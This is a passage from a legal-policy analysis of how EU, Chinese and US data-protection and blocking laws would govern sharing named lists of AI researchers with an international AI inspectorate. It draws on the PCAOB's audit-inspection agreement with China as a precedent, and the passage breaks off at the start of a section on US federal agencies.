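The text of the GDPR favours Talus, since its transfer chapter names international organisations. *The GDPR and International Organizations* reports that the Commission has informally taken the same line, although on another view the regulation might in principle apply to such organisations directly, subject to their immunities. The UN's case is stronger in international law. EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog, published the argument that countries outside an organisation may mostly treat it like a foreign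 state, but that its members have promised it more. All EU states are parties to the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities. The EDPB was slow to address the issue. *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46(2)(a)*, a submission on the draft, criticised the draft for never using the term "international law". The final version states that the GDPR does not affect immunities, but it still applies the transfer rules to senders.

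In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, tried to answer this question with a template for those institutions to use when they send data to international organisations. The template, published with the *EDPS Decision on the EDPS Model Administrative Arrangement*, allows an organisation to use an internal supervisor if that supervisor is independent, serves a fixed term, can be removed only for cause, and can order the deletion of unlawfully used data. Complaints may go to arbitration or to a tribunal within the organisation, as long as the mechanism exists before the parties sign and its decisions bind the organisation.

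The model would apply if an EU body such as the Commission's AI Office submitted the lists for the whole Union. A French ministry could borrow its clauses but would need authorisation from the CNIL. Either way, the model is non-binding, and the organisation must confirm that its own rules already guarantee the safeguards. Serpa Soares had rejected an earlier draft because it regulated onward transfers and required oversight and redress that the UN considered incompatible with its status. The final text still contains versions of all three provisions, so it probably hasn't satisfied the UN.

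An AI inspectorate could avoid much of this dispute if its founders kept it outside the UN. Its treaty would not have the Charter's priority under Article 103, and France could negotiate the terms of supervision before joining. The EPO shows that an organisation with its own supervisor can meet the EU's standard. According to SCL's *EDPB holds recent plenary including opinion on UK adequacy decision*, the EDPB took the EPO case as evidence that the transfer rules can work for international organisations while respecting their status.

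The founders would still have good reasons to grant immunity. If the CNIL could order the inspectorate to delete a list, a French authority could halt an inspection of France, and every other party would want the same power. Immunity also protects researchers, because the country that hosts the inspectorate could not lawfully seize its files or make it hand over the names. An internal supervisor preserves both benefits, but negotiators would have to agree on who appoints it. The United States and China would take a close interest in that choice, because a supervisor that can make inspectors delete names can end an investigation.

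## What does Chinese law require before personnel records leave China?

Chinese law would probably let the government send the Beijing developer's 500 names to an inspectorate, but the developer would take a serious risk by sending them on its own. Unlike a French ministry, which has to find a legal permission before it can disclose anything, the Chinese government already has several ways to grant permission, and most of them leave it free to refuse or add conditions later. The other parties to an agreement would have more reason to worry about that discretion than about China's privacy rules.

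The National People's Congress passed two laws in 2021 that contain the main provisions. The *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), known as the PIPL, protects individuals and resembles the GDPR in many respects. The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) protects the state's interest in all data, including data that isn't about people. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, have added detailed rules. These laws and rules were written with companies and foreign courts in mind, so we can only infer how they would affect a treaty inspectorate.

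### Collecting the names inside China

The developer's report to a Chinese ministry stays in China, but it still needs a legal basis. Article 13 of the PIPL lists consent and six alternatives. One covers human-resources management under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts, and another covers "statutory duties or obligations". The article has no equivalent to the GDPR's legitimate-interests basis. The Beijing developer would therefore need a Chinese law requiring the declaration, much as the Paris developer needs a French one.

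Under Article 23, a controller must tell people which party will receive their information and obtain their "separate consent" to that particular disclosure. Read literally, Article 13 removes the need for consent when one of the alternatives to it applies, so a developer acting under a statutory duty would not have to ask 500 people. The ministry must stay within the powers and procedures set by laws and administrative regulations. It must also notify the researchers, unless the law requires confidentiality or notice would hinder its work. A government could easily invoke that exception to keep the list secret from the people on it, which would make the list less accurate, just as in France.

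### The export thresholds

Article 38 requires anyone sending personal information abroad to pass a CAC security assessment, obtain certification from a specialist institution, sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient, or meet another condition in Chinese law. Article 40 makes the security assessment compulsory for large exporters and for operators of critical information infrastructure, such as important energy or telecommunications networks. Both must also store in China the personal information they collect there.

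The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) relaxed these requirements considerably. A company's total exports since 1 January of the current year determine which procedure applies:

| What the company exports | Procedure, unless an exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive information on up to 100,000 people | None of the three |
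| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Any personal information held by a critical infrastructure operator | Security assessment |
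| Any important data | Security assessment |

A list of 500 names is far below these thresholds. If the developer is an ordinary company and the list contains no sensitive information or important data, exporting it may require none of the three procedures. But the threshold applies to everything the company exports in a year, so if the developer had already sent the details of 100,000 Chinese customers to a foreign affiliate, the exemption might not cover the list.

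Sensitive information is a more likely problem. Article 28 of the PIPL defines it as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include health, financial accounts, religious belief, "specific identity" and whereabouts. The four columns of the Beijing list are not obviously sensitive, but payroll files are, because they contain bank details and sick leave. Monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", as MIRI's draft treaty provides, would also produce sensitive information. A lawyer could also argue that the whole Beijing list is sensitive, since a leak would show foreign intelligence services whom to threaten.

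If that argument succeeded, 500 entries would require a standard contract or certification. An inspectorate with immunity would probably object to signing a contract written by a member state's regulator, as the UN objected to the European Commission's draft clauses. Certification became a more realistic option on 1 January 2026, when the CAC's certification measures came into force, according to Global Law Experts. Before then, the route existed in law but not in practice (Gong, Dong and Xia, *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime Part III*). Certification might suit a developer that reports every quarter, but the developer would still have to give notice and to get approval under the blocking provisions.

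### Why the personnel exemption does not fit

The 2024 rules also exempt exports of employees' information that are genuinely necessary for cross-border human-resources management, provided that the management follows lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. This exemption serves companies that run payroll or appoint managers from a foreign head office. Comparing names with salaries to verify a staff list is not human-resources management, so the exemption would not cover an inspector.

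The developer could add a clause on treaty inspections to its staff handbook, but inspection would still not count as personnel management. The CAC reads the exemption narrowly even for ordinary employers. In an official Q&A from October 2025, summarised in Zhou's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*, it declined to say that passport and bank details always qualify. A company must show that each item is necessary for managing staff. According to Gong and colleagues, the exemption also excludes job candidates, so it would not help inspectors learn whom the developer was about to hire.

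The exemption for contracts does not apply, for a similar reason. It covers exports needed to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as booking a foreign hotel, but performing a researcher's employment contract does not require sending personnel records to a foreign inspector.

### Notice and consent

An exporter exempt from the three procedures still has other duties. Under Article 39, it must tell each person the recipient's name and contact details, what kinds of information the recipient will receive, why and how the recipient will use it, and how the person can exercise their rights against the recipient. The exporter must also obtain each person's separate consent. Article 55 requires the exporter to assess the effect on individuals beforehand, and it must keep the report for at least three years.

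Consent would cause the same difficulties in China as in France, because the PIPL also requires it to be voluntary and allows people to withdraw it. Article 13 again seems to remove the need for consent where a statutory duty applies. But the CAC weakened that reading in October 2025, when it stated that a company using the contract exemption must still obtain separate consent, even though Article 13 lists performing a contract as an alternative to consent. A Chinese implementing law should therefore state expressly that the declaration and its export do not depend on consent.

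Notice is easier to provide and worth keeping. The developer could send each researcher a letter that names the inspectorate and lists the four fields. If the agreement applied the same procedure everywhere, the letter would also meet the EDPB's expectation of individual notice.

### When looking at a record counts as exporting it

Chinese rules treat remote access as an export. If the payroll stays on a server in Beijing but an inspector in another country can search, open or download it, the developer is providing data abroad. In its October 2025 answers, the CAC added that the deciding factor is where the access takes place. Zhou reports that staff of a foreign body do not cause a cross-border transfer if they read the data while in China and do not send it out.

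European law, by contrast, treats showing the list to an international inspector in Paris as a transfer. In Beijing, the same inspector could apparently read all 500 entries in a meeting room without triggering the export procedures. If she took 12 names back to headquarters in a notebook, those 12 entries would leave China, as would any entry she named in a report.

The CAC was answering a question about companies, so its answer is good authority on the meaning of "overseas" but weaker on international inspections. Even with that answer, the developer still needs a legal basis for showing staff records to another organisation, and the blocking provisions depend on who receives the data, wherever the recipient is.

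### Records held by the state

Reporting through a ministry makes the export much easier in Europe. In China, it removes the problem of the blocking provisions, but Article 36 of the PIPL requires state organs to store personal information in the country and to conduct a security assessment if they truly need to provide it abroad. Article 37 extends this rule to organisations that administer public affairs under legal authority, which would probably include the body holding social-insurance files.

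The exemption for small exports probably does not apply to state organs. Article 40, on companies, allows the CAC to waive the security assessment, but Article 36, on state organs, provides no waiver, and Article 33 gives the special rules for state organs priority. A ministry sending 500 names might therefore need an assessment even if the developer could send the same names without one.

The storage rule allows a copy abroad, since the same article provides for sending information out. It does not specify who must carry out the assessment or how long it may take. A government could therefore finish the work before its first declaration was due if it supported the agreement, or keep the assessment open for months if it had lost interest. The other parties would find it hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

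### The treaty gateway

Article 38 also provides that if a treaty or agreement China has joined sets conditions for providing personal information abroad, those conditions "may be followed". The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, repeats this rule. Gong and colleagues treat this rule as an exemption from the ordinary export procedures and give judicial assistance under the Hague Evidence Convention as an example.

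Because the PIPL's treaty provision uses the word "may", it lets a Chinese exporter rely on treaty conditions without clearly requiring officials to accept them in place of the ordinary procedures. The PIPL uses stronger language elsewhere. For example, where another law requires written consent for the use of sensitive information, that requirement "shall prevail". An official who insisted on a security assessment might put China in breach of the treaty, but would have an argument under the PIPL.

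A treaty must also set conditions for the developer to follow. A general promise of cooperation would help the developer little, but a detailed annex like the one European regulators want would help much more. A non-binding statement by two presidents would probably not count as a treaty or agreement, and even a signed treaty may need ratification before officials rely on it.

The treaty gateway is also narrow. It appears in the article on export conditions and does not mention the security assessment for state organs, the duty to inform people, or the approval required by the blocking provisions. Most importantly, it covers only personal information. Article 37 of the 2024 regulation separately requires a security assessment for important data and has no exception for treaties.

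### A Chinese law that orders the export

Article 35 of the same regulation provides a firmer legal basis for export. It permits the export of personal information when necessary "to perform statutory duties or obligations", an exemption that the 2024 CAC rules did not have. Gong and colleagues read it as covering duties under Chinese law, so a demand from an inspectorate would not be enough by itself. The Chinese legislature could create such a duty by ordering each developer, or a ministry, to send specified fields to the inspectorate by a specified date.

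Such a law would give the developer a legal basis under Article 13 of the PIPL, strengthen the case for dispensing with consent, and open an export route that doesn't depend on how officials interpret "may be followed". The regulation also exempts a company performing a statutory duty from the risk assessment otherwise required before it gives important data to someone else.

It does not excuse the company from the government security assessment for exporting important data. A national law ranks above a State Council regulation, so the legislature could expressly waive that assessment. Chinese security agencies might resist, because a waiver would prevent them from reviewing each new list. A compromise would be to assess the system once, before the treaty entered into force. Under the 2024 CAC rules, an assessment is valid for three years, and the exporter can apply for another three. The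 approval covers only the purpose, fields and scale that the authorities examined, so inspectors who later asked for an extra column might have to wait for a new assessment.

### Could a list of researchers be important data?

The State Council's regulation defines important data as data in a particular field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Article 21 of the Data Security Law sets up a system for grading data by importance and by the harm a leak would cause. Huld explains in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* that companies had little guidance on how to apply this system until a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, took effect in October 2024.

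The standard grades data as general, important or core, with core the most sensitive. According to CISTEC's (2024) Japanese translation of the main provisions, data are important if a leak would cause ordinary harm to national security and core if the harm would be serious. Data are general if a leak would affect only individuals or organisations, however severe the harm. The grade of the Beijing list therefore depends on whether a leak would harm China's national security or only the 500 people and their employer.

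Officials who wanted to classify the list as important could find plenty of support in the standard, since any one of several factors can be enough. The standard covers data that bear on China's scientific strength or international competitiveness, data that may affect the security of AI, and data that could help someone carry out "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or secrets) against important targets. Its example of this last category is the sensitive client lists of government bodies and defence companies, but a list of the people who build a country's best AI models would be at least as useful to an attacker.

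The Beijing Municipal Government's trial measures for managing its data-export negative list include reference rules for companies in the city's special economic zones. These rules classify as important any high-value sensitive data that relate to an industry's competitiveness and arise from research, production or business management. Personnel records arise from business management, so they could fall under this definition. The rules also mention digital profiles of sensitive groups, with former soldiers as the example.

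There are also reasonable arguments against classifying a staff list as important data. Under the national standard, data affecting only an organisation or individual citizens are generally not important, and the standard's examples of scientific data include source code, circuit layouts and test results. Beijing's entry for AI services likewise lists training data, algorithms and control programs, but not staff. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2025 negative list, which sets out the data that need an export procedure in particular industries, gives similar examples in its section on AI. However, that section covers only exports of training data, so the fact that it omits personnel does not clear a staff list for export.

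The list's section on medicines is a better comparison. It treats the names, job titles, education and work histories of health professionals and clinical researchers as ordinary personal information, and requires a security assessment only when a company exports the details of 200,000 people or more. Officials evidently do not regard every professional biography as a security matter. But the same section gives the number of medical staff as an example of important data on medical resources. A treaty that used headcounts instead of names would avoid most privacy law, but the headcounts could still fall under China's rules on important data.

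The national declaration is the strongest candidate for classification as important data. Under the standard, officials should consider what data reveal in combination, as Huld notes. A single developer's list shows how one company divides its staff. If the ministry combined every Chinese developer's list, the result would show the size and distribution of the country's frontier workforce, and comparing two quarterly versions would show where the country was moving people. An official could therefore plausibly classify the combined list as important data even if each developer's list was only general data.

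Neither the CAC's rules nor the State Council's regulation requires a company to seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. Conventus Law reports that the CAC has also given an assurance that a company will not be penalized solely for failing to identify important data if no sector standard exists and nobody has told it to identify such data. A Beijing developer that had received no notice could therefore treat the list as general data for now.

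The government can end that position by notifying a company that its data is important. The company then has two months to apply for a security assessment if it wants to keep exporting the data, and the CAC has refused to allow longer for complicated cases, according to Zhou. If China accepted named lists in the treaty and classified them as important a year later, the second year's list would need an approval that the first did not. Negotiators could guard against this by having China classify the agreed fields, and complete any assessment, before the first declaration.

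Core data would be even harder to export. They include data that concern national security or the lifelines of the economy, and Beijing's measures exclude them from the negative-list system and require stricter management. The label would be hard to justify for four data fields on 500 civilian employees, but easier if the national list also showed who worked on defence projects. Some of that information might be a state secret, which a separate law governs.

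### Is an inspectorate a foreign law enforcement authority?

The most relevant blocking provisions are Article 41 of the PIPL and Article 36 of the Data Security Law. Under both, Chinese authorities handle requests from "foreign judicial or law enforcement" authorities in line with treaties and Chinese law, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Nobody may give such an authority data stored in China without the approval of the "competent authorities". The PIPL provision covers personal information, while the Data Security Law covers data of any kind, so it would also apply to pseudonymised records and headcounts.

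If the parties inspected one another, these provisions might well apply to an American official's request for the Beijing developer's payroll, because Chinese lawyers use the term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, for administrative regulators as well as police. It is much less certain that the provisions would apply to a request from an international inspectorate.

The wording suggests that these articles do not cover the inspectorate. The English translation of Article 36 switches between "foreign" and "overseas", but the Chinese text uses *waiguo*, literally "foreign country", in both places. Equality and reciprocity are also principles for dealings between states. Article 12 of the PIPL lists international organisations beside countries and regions as partners in developing data protection rules, but Article 41 does not mention them. China would presumably be a member of the inspectorate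 and help to govern it, which makes "foreign" an odd description. And inspectors who compare a declaration with a payroll are checking whether a state has kept a promise, not enforcing a law against the company.

Both provisions arguably cover an inspectorate, because their purpose is to stop outsiders from going around the Chinese government to obtain data from people in China. If an inspectorate fell outside them, foreign governments could use it to obtain data they could not lawfully request themselves, especially if the inspectors were on loan from those governments. The inspectorate's findings might also lead to penalties, which makes its work look more like enforcement. MIRI's draft pairs national penalties with international monitoring, so a Chinese official could reasonably see the two as parts of one enforcement system.

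China's membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention weakens this argument a little. If that treaty's inspectors count as foreign law enforcement, a Chinese chemical plant would need approval each time it showed them a file. But Chinese officials accompany such inspections, so approval may be implicit, and the practice does not settle which reading is correct.

On balance, the text supports treating an inspectorate that only verifies as outside the blocking provisions. That reading would be weaker if the treaty let the inspectorate summon researchers, order companies to produce documents or fine them.

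If the provisions apply, every direct disclosure by the developer needs approval. Neither article names the competent authority, sets a deadline or specifies whether one approval can cover a series of disclosures. Inspectors who asked why a researcher was no longer on the payroll could wait weeks for an answer, which would allow time to prepare a false explanation. However, the wording does not rule out a standing approval for agreed data fields, and China has previously approved foreign access to company records by letting American audit inspectors see Chinese firms' working papers.

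If the provisions do not apply, the developer can answer without that approval, but it must still follow the export rules. Article 42 of the PIPL also allows the CAC to restrict or prohibit the supply of personal information to overseas organisations that harm Chinese citizens' information rights or endanger national security. The CAC could use that power against an inspectorate it was in a dispute with, unless the treaty prevented it.

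An agreement could declare that the inspectorate is not a foreign law enforcement authority, but Chinese officials would still have to accept that description under their own law. A standing approval, written into Chinese law and naming the responsible authority, would be safer because it would work whether or not officials accepted the description.

### Penalties and recent enforcement

The penalties apply to companies and to the people responsible within them. The penalties could overlap if a developer sent the inspectorate a list that turned out to be important data.

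| Breach | Ordinary case | Serious case | Maximum fine for a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful export of personal information | Warning and order to correct; up to RMB 1 million for refusing | Up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover | RMB 1 million |
| Unlawful export of important data | Warning; RMB 100,000 to 1 million possible | RMB 1 million to 10 million | RMB 1 million |
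| Giving data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval | Warning; RMB 100,000 to 1 million possible | RMB 1 million to 5 million | RMB 500,000 |

Breaking the rules on core data in a way that endangers national security carries a fine of RMB 2 million to 10 million and may lead to prosecution. A leading AI company could easily pay the maximum, about US$1.4 million, but in serious cases the authorities may also suspend its business or revoke its licence. If a state organ such as a ministry neglects its duties under either law, the officials responsible may face discipline, but the organ itself is not fined. These much lighter penalties are another reason for the state to submit the list itself.

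Enforcement against exporters has increased. In September 2025 China's public security authorities announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customer data to its French head office without an assessment, a standard contract or certification. The company had also failed to inform customers properly, to obtain their separate consent, and to encrypt or de-identify the data. A developer exporting a list of only 500 people could repeat the failures over notice and consent, even if the list was small enough to be exempt from the export procedures.

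In July 2026 the Shanghai branch of the CAC disclosed an RMB 10 million fine against the Shanghai business of Ctrip, a travel company. It was the highest fine so far for breaking the rules on cross-border transfers, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). The regulator said Ctrip had not met the security assessment requirements but did not explain how. The maximum fine for an ordinary breach is RMB 1 million, so China Briefing infers that the regulator considered this one serious. Both cases involved companies with large numbers of customers, so they are poor evidence of how a regulator would treat a short staff list sent under a treaty.

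The revised Cybersecurity Law also reaches further abroad. According to JunHe, it imposes liability for any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the earlier version required serious harm to critical infrastructure, and it lets the authorities freeze assets in grave cases. An inspectorate might want immunity from that provision, as well as from European courts, in case it lost Chinese records in a hack.

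To make its rules more predictable, the CAC published another set of answers on cross-border transfers in July 2026, as MLex reported in *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026). The CAC could use the same format to tell developers whether a treaty list is important data and whether inspectors count as foreign law enforcement. Until it does, a personnel manager in Beijing who could be personally fined RMB 500,000 has good reason to ask for written approval before showing inspectors the payroll.

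## How did US audit inspectors get to see personal data in China?

Chinese regulators approved the access after an American law put about 200 Chinese companies at risk of removal from US stock exchanges. Under an August 2022 agreement, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read complete audit files, including personal data. The Data Security Law and the PIPL were already in force, so the case is good evidence of what Chinese authorities will approve under those laws when they want a deal.

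Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors check the audits, not the companies. They read *work papers*, the files in which auditors record what they examined and why they accepted the company's figures. An auditor who tests a company's wage bill may keep an extract from its payroll, so work papers can contain some of the data that AI inspectors would want. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions. For over a decade, China was the main jurisdiction that refused it access.

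### Why China kept the files closed

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued confidentiality rules for Chinese companies listed abroad. As Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, explains, a foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect on site. Even then, Chinese authorities had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their results. A revised Securities Law added a statutory ban in March 2020. Its Article 177 forbids overseas securities regulators to gather evidence directly in China, and forbids anyone there to give them documents about securities business without government approval, according to the SEC's *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers*. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator.)

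Some audit papers reached American regulators, but only after filtering. According to the National Law Review, the accounting firm removed state secrets and other sensitive information, hired independent lawyers to certify the screening, and then sent what was left to the CSRC for review. An AI inspectorate that received a payroll filtered this way would learn nothing about the people a developer wanted to hide.

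Two attempts at cooperation failed. A memorandum signed in 2013 dealt mainly with exchanging information for enforcement cases and did not lead to inspections. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm, but the PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some work papers and redacted others, citing sensitive information or state secrets. In late 2021 the authorities still insisted on reviewing papers before the PCAOB saw them and would give access only under a cooperative agreement. Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the PCAOB's answer that it had met similar legal requirements elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The CSRC replied, in remarks published by China's State Council, that the PCAOB's report did not fully or objectively reflect China's position and efforts.

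### The threat of delisting

The *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, which became law in December 2020, gave the Americans bargaining power. It requires the PCAOB to decide whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections. If the PCAOB found this for three consecutive years, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that had kept using auditors in that jurisdiction. The decision covers a whole jurisdiction, as Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* points out, so refusing access to a few sensitive files in China could count against every Chinese company listed in New York.

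In December 2021, the PCAOB made its first finding against China, covering dozens of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021). In the 13 months through September 2021, 15 of them had signed audit reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Trading bans could have begun in 2024, and bills in Congress would have brought them forward to 2023. The law probably pushed China into an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

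China could also protect its most sensitive companies by taking them off American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, announced that they would voluntarily leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee thinks this likely signaled that the government would put national security ahead of access to American capital when the two conflicted.

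### What the protocol allows

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol, along with two further protocols on inspections and investigations. The PCAOB (2022) said when announcing the deal that it had "no loopholes and no exceptions". Outsiders cannot check this because the text is unpublished, reportedly at China's request.

The category most relevant to a named personnel list is *restricted data*, which includes personally identifiable information. Inspectors see this data unredacted but on a "view only" basis, a method the PCAOB had already used in some other countries. They may still keep any of it they need to support their findings, and they may pass it to the SEC, which can use it in enforcement cases. On the same terms, an inspector in Beijing could read all 500 payroll entries and leave with only the few that did not match the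 developer's list.

Each side described the agreement in its own way. China Daily (2022) reported Chinese officials' explanation that sending the papers through the Chinese side would protect information security. The Congressional Research Service set the two governments' statements next to each other and found several differences:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides communicate thoroughly when they plan inspections |
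| Work papers | Inspectors see everything, without redaction | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to audit staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Personal data | View-only, but inspectors may keep what they need | Both sides must agree on how to use and protect it |
| Scope | The SEC may use the information for all its purposes | Oversight covers audit firms, not the companies they audit |

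Most of these pairs are compatible. For example, the PCAOB can freely choose which audits to inspect and still have the CSRC fetch the files. But fetching the files lets the CSRC see what the inspectors are looking at and control how quickly they get it. The Congressional Research Service warned that China could use this role to slow or influence inspections. A declaring state that handled every request from an AI inspectorate could do the same.

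### How China changed its rules

China revised its 2009 rules to let the inspectors in. A draft of April 2022 dropped the requirement that on-site inspections be carried out mainly by Chinese authorities and that foreign regulators rely on the results, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). The final rules, in force since March 2023, kept that change. Under them, foreign inspections go through a cooperation mechanism between regulators, and companies and auditors still need Chinese approval before they hand anything over. China did not amend Article 177 of the Securities Law, the statute that had kept the inspectors out.

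The CSRC also made companies more responsible for controlling what their auditors receive. Lee quotes a CSRC official as saying that work papers generally contain no state secrets, "individual privacy" or vast user data. Promising not to redact a file is much easier if companies have kept secrets out of it from the start. An AI developer could try something similar by describing its researchers' projects vaguely in its personnel records. Inspectors would then see complete records but learn little about anyone's work. The developer could hardly leave out names and salaries, though, because it needs them to pay people.

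### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB tested the agreement almost at once. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022), more than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and eight of their audits. The staff chose five audits at the outset and added three later, one because a firm disclosed new information on the first day of field work. AI inspectors would benefit greatly from the same freedom to add targets partway through, since a mismatch in one record usually raises questions about another.

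The PCAOB chose kinds of audit that China had previously closed to it, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. The Congressional Research Service noted in September that the first batch contained no state companies managed by the central government. Both statements can be true, because the Chinese state owns many companies that the central government does not manage directly, but the absence of centrally managed companies suggests that the test did not include the hardest cases.

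Inspectors read thousands of pages on site and asked for copies twice, halfway through and at the end. Chinese authorities delivered both sets on time. The PCAOB supplied the names of witnesses on 22 August, and the CSRC arranged for them to testify on the dates the PCAOB had proposed in October and November. The witnesses could therefore have been coached for more than five weeks. Coaching is a tolerable risk in an audit inspection, where most of the evidence is on paper, but it would be a serious one if inspectors wanted to ask a researcher about a covert project.

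On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its findings against China. SEC chair Gensler (2022) confirmed in *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* that China had kept its main commitments, "at least in 2022". Later that month Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

It is not entirely clear how inspectors saw the personal data. The PCAOB says Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. A CSRC official, in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), said the Chinese side had given "proper treatment" to certain data, such as personally identifiable information, in accordance with the agreement. This probably refers to the view-only procedure, which would make the two accounts consistent. But the phrase could also cover masking some details, and nobody outside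 the two governments can check it against the agreement's text. The claim that inspectors saw everything therefore depends mainly on the word of American regulators. They had reason to want a success, but a suspicious Congress was also watching them.

### From 2023 to 2026

The access has lasted, despite complaints. As of September 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect against any jurisdiction. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was really "robust", amid suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

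Eight months later the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the organisation to visit mainland China. During the four-day visit he met the CSRC's chairman and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He also watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). Their presence in a mainland city is significant because in 2022 the Congressional Research Service worried that confining inspectors to Hong Kong kept them at a distance and let China control what reached them.

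Access has also had consequences for named individuals. In March 2024 the PCAOB penalised three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm, Caixin reported. China did not end the cooperation over the penalties.

### How much carries over to AI researchers

Access was in one respect harder to arrange for the PCAOB than it would be for an AI inspectorate. The PCAOB is an American regulator that can punish the firms it inspects, and China's blocking provisions exist more or less to keep such regulators out. If China could approve access for the PCAOB, it could presumably approve access for an international body that it helps to govern. The protocol also shows that one arrangement can cover inspections year after year, although Chinese officials still handle the documents each time.

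However, China had an unusual incentive to sign. Its securities secrecy rules dated from 2009, and neither a memorandum nor a pilot had got around them, but it signed twenty months after the delisting law. This suggests that the legal objections were always negotiable and that China had lacked a reason to negotiate. An AI agreement would need its own incentive. The obvious one is reciprocity, since China would get to check the San Francisco developer's list in return for opening the Beijing developer's. That may be a weaker incentive than avoiding a trading ban, because a state that regretted the agreement could leave it and lose only its view of the other side's records.

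An AI agreement also could not offer the exit that the five state-owned companies used when they delisted from the New York Stock Exchange. A company that delists eventually leaves the PCAOB's jurisdiction, and American investors are no less protected as a result. But a developer that withdrew its most sensitive researchers from a national declaration would defeat the declaration's purpose.

The protocol is an arrangement between regulators that neither country ratified, so it is also weak evidence of how Chinese law would treat a treaty, including whether officials would accept treaty conditions in place of the PIPL's export procedures and how they would handle a list they had classified as important data. Chinese officials could also withdraw their cooperation without breaking a ratified agreement. The delisting law deters them from doing so, but an agreement between an inspectorate and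 a Chinese ministry would, by itself, carry no such deterrent.

The biggest difference between inspecting audits and verifying a list of AI personnel is the sensitivity of the data. Names appear in audit files incidentally, and a foreign intelligence service would gain far less from learning who approved an invoice than from a list of leading AI researchers. The CSRC says the files contain hardly any private or secret information, so China conceded less than the phrase "complete access" implies. China might accept view-only access to a list of researchers, but it would be much less likely to let inspectors pass the names to an American agency, as the PCAOB may do with restricted data.

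Work connected with the military would be harder still to inspect. In November 2026 the US House Select Committee on the CCP published a press release, *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*, about a failed inspection by the US Food and Drug Administration. Inspecting a Beijing developer that shared researchers with the armed forces would probably be more like inspecting the hospital than inspecting the auditors.

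## Does US law stand in the way of a named list?

Very little in US law forbids the San Francisco developer to show inspectors its list, and China would expect it to do so in return for access in Beijing. The United States has no general federal privacy statute covering private employees, so unlike the Paris developer, it does not need a legal basis to disclose its 500 names. But no existing law requires it to disclose them for this purpose, and the Constitution limits what inspectors can do without the developer's consent.

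### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees' data in full since January 2023, when a temporary exemption for employers expired. It applies to large businesses, which would include any frontier developer. A researcher in San Francisco can ask what data her employer holds about her, have it corrected, and tell the company not to sell it. The company must also limit its use of the data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purposes for which it collected the data, or for compatible purposes that it has disclosed. But she has no general right to block a disclosure, and sending her name to an inspectorate is not a sale if the company gets nothing in return.

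The act does not stop a company from complying with federal, state or local law, or with inquiries from federal, state or local authorities, so it would not block a declaration ordered by federal statute. A letter from the inspectorate would not fall under this exception, because the inspectorate is an international body. A developer that volunteered the names would have to argue that the disclosure was compatible with the purpose of employing people. California's constitution also gives residents a right to privacy that they can enforce against private companies. A court would weigh that right against the reasons for the disclosure, but a valid federal statute would prevail over it.

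### What a federal agency may pass on

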